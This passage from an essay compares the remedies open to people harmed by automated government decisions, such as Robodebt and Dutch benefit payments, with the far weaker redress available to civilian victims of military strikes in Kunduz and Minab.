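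The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Green's evidence is mainly about officials who routinely check a machine's output. A tribunal member hears from a claimant who disputes the output, has good reason to point out the mistake and usually brings evidence. It would make sense to require agencies to give the justification Green calls for before they adopt a tool, keep the right of appeal, and make an agency that loses an appeal check every similar case. That last requirement would have ended Robodebt after Carney's ruling.

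### What a victim of a military decision can obtain

These civilian remedies are slow and uneven, but people harmed in war have far less.

| | Civilian decision | Military strike |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal | A tribunal or court can reverse a cut, a debt or a refusal | Nobody can reverse the strike, and courts often refuse to hear claims |
| Disclosure | In the EU, a person can demand an explanation of how software used their data | The armed forces usually decide what to publish |
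| Compensation | Refunds, damages or a payment scheme | Often a voluntary payment, with no admission of liability |

The US Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for negligence, but it excludes claims arising abroad or from wartime combat. After the 2015 attack on the hospital in Kunduz, the US military offered about $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person injured. The minimum payment to a Dutch parent was roughly five times what a family in Kunduz received for a death.

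An earlier case from the same city went before German courts. In September 2009 a German colonel, Georg Klein, called in an air strike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen, and the bombs killed dozens of civilians. Germany made voluntary payments of $5,000 to many of the families. In 2016 its Federal Court of Justice rejected claims for damages, holding that the ordinary law on officials' liability does not cover combat by German forces abroad.

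Abdul Hanan, who had lost two sons, took Germany to the European Court of Human Rights, which examined whether the state had investigated properly and found in 2021 that it had. He lost, but an independent court had checked the state's account of the deaths. The families in Minab have not been able to obtain such a check.

Some of the difference is unavoidable. A benefits office could warn a claimant that software has flagged their case and invite a response, but an army cannot do the same for a rocket crew whose truck has been flagged. The army also has good reasons to protect its sources and methods. These reasons are much weaker once a strike is over and the dead turn out to be civilians. If a credit agency has to explain a score while a judge protects its trade secrets, a similar procedure could let the drilling crew's families learn that nobody had tested the software inland.
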